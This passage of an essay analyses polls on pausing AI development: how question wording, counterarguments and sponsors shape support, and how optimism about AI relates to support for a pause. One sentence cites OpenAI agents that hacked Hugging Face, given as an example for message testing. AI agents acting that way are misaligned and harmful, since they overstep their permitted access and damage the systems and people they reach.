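In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, estimates rose most, on average, among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine became more worried, and none became less worried. Of the ten self-described experts, none became more worried and two became less so. The study has obvious weaknesses, because the speaker was one of its two authors and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But the difference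 between newcomers and experts suggests that the same arguments would affect the general public more than they would affect people who have followed the debate for years.

The most likely reason for the contradiction is that the speaker at Harvard could answer each counterargument, while in the AI Impacts survey the counterargument came last. The comment on AI Impacts suggests following each counterargument with a response, which might cancel out the effect of merely learning that a counterargument exists. If so, a poll that ends with a warning about lost cures would find less support for a pause than one that ends with the supporters' answer, even if both polls used the same sentences.

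Supporters would also have to choose which answer to give. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that when messages were tested on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to make people act. Existential risk had the least in every demographic group. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moving on to the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, and only then to catastrophe.

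However, Engagious was looking for arguments for "safety guardrails", and focus groups can't show how many voters would change their minds. Supporters of a pause might succeed by answering a warning about lost growth with one about lost jobs, but no published randomised experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested that reply or any other exchange of arguments about a pause.

All of these studies also measured opinions within a single session, so they can't show whether the changes lasted. A better model is the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which describes an October 2025 event where 202 Americans discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law. The organisers compared the participants with control groups. Colorado's law covers algorithms that make decisions about people, not the development of more powerful AI, but the same design could test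 support for a pause, especially if the organisers contacted everyone again a few months later.

### People who expect more good than harm

The best argument against a pause may be that AI will do a great deal of good. Opinion in China can help show what people who already believe this think of a pause, because people there are unusually optimistic about AI. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, the country's two most prestigious universities. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7% disagreed.

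Thirty-five per cent of the students supported pausing large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months, while 43% were against. At most 44% of the optimists supported the pause, even if every supporter was an optimist. At least 15% of all the students were optimists who supported it, or about one optimist in five. So people who expect AI to do good can still back a pause, but most of these optimists didn't.

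Even apart from the benefits, the students had little reason to want a pause, since only 17% thought AI could threaten the human race and 64% thought it couldn't. To learn whether people think the benefits outweigh the danger, a pollster would need to study people who expect plenty of both. Such people seem to be more common in the United States. In the survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), majorities rated AI's benefits as good reasons to develop advanced systems and its risks as good reasons not to. Most respondents wanted an immediate pause.

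The Chinese students were optimistic, but 85% still wanted their government to regulate AI. Corvino and Li also describe a survey by a research organisation in Beijing, in which 91% of Chinese respondents supported mandatory rules on ethics and safety for AI models used in public services. Only 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

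Trust in government might be part of the explanation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found more support for regulation among people in the United States who trusted the government, and less among those who trusted AI companies or AI itself. Someone who trusts both the technology and the officials overseeing it could easily want rules but see no need to stop development.

The students may not have answered fully frankly, because they had to give their account name on the messaging app WeChat to be paid, and the Chinese government favours both AI development and AI regulation. Students at elite universities in Beijing also stand to gain more from AI than most people in China. The result is still a warning for supporters of a pause elsewhere. If Americans became as hopeful about AI as these students, and as unafraid of it, majority support for a pause might well disappear, though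 majority support for safety rules would probably survive.

### Who pays for the polls

Many of these polls come from organisations with a stake in the result. AI Impacts published a list of early pause polls and noted that the AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution, and that Rethink Priorities and some other pollsters might also have agendas. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, describe Rethink Priorities as independent and non-partisan, and say that no candidate or party committee funds it. That addresses partisan bias, but a non-partisan organisation can still have strong views about AI.

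If sponsors who favour caution were inflating support for a pause, their figures should be higher than those of polling firms that publish their own surveys.

| Published by | Year | Policy | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, with both sides' arguments | 2023 | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, with both sides' arguments | 2023 | Pause on some kinds of AI research | 51% | 25% |
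| AI Policy Institute, from AI Impacts | 2023 | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |
| Verasight | 2025 | Temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | Immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% | – |

In both years, the groups that favour caution found slightly less support than the polling firms did. The AI Policy Institute's figure is the lowest in the table, and the Future of Life Institute's is three points below Verasight's. These groups asked about somewhat stricter proposals, since a "legally enforced" pause sounds tougher than a six-month one, and proof of safety is harder to supply than new regulations. So the comparison can't rule out a small bias, but it shows no sign of a large one. Even Newt Gingrich's company found 66% in favour of limits before it warned people about China.

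To check its results, the AI Policy Institute also paid YouGov in 2023 to repeat some of its questions word for word. The answers were close, which suggests that the institute's online samples are reasonable. The comparison can't show whether the questions were fair, since both polls used the same wording.

A sponsor has much more influence over the questions and which answers get publicized. In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed that companies should hold off on building smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they can control it. Eighty-two per cent agreed and 8% disagreed. The statement mentioned no drawbacks or opposing view, and people tend to agree with statements they are given. Yet only 21% of the same voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to mandatory safety standards. Both figures are about holding back more powerful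 AI until it is safe, so a campaign for a pause could quote the 82% and a campaign against one could quote the 21% without misreporting the poll.
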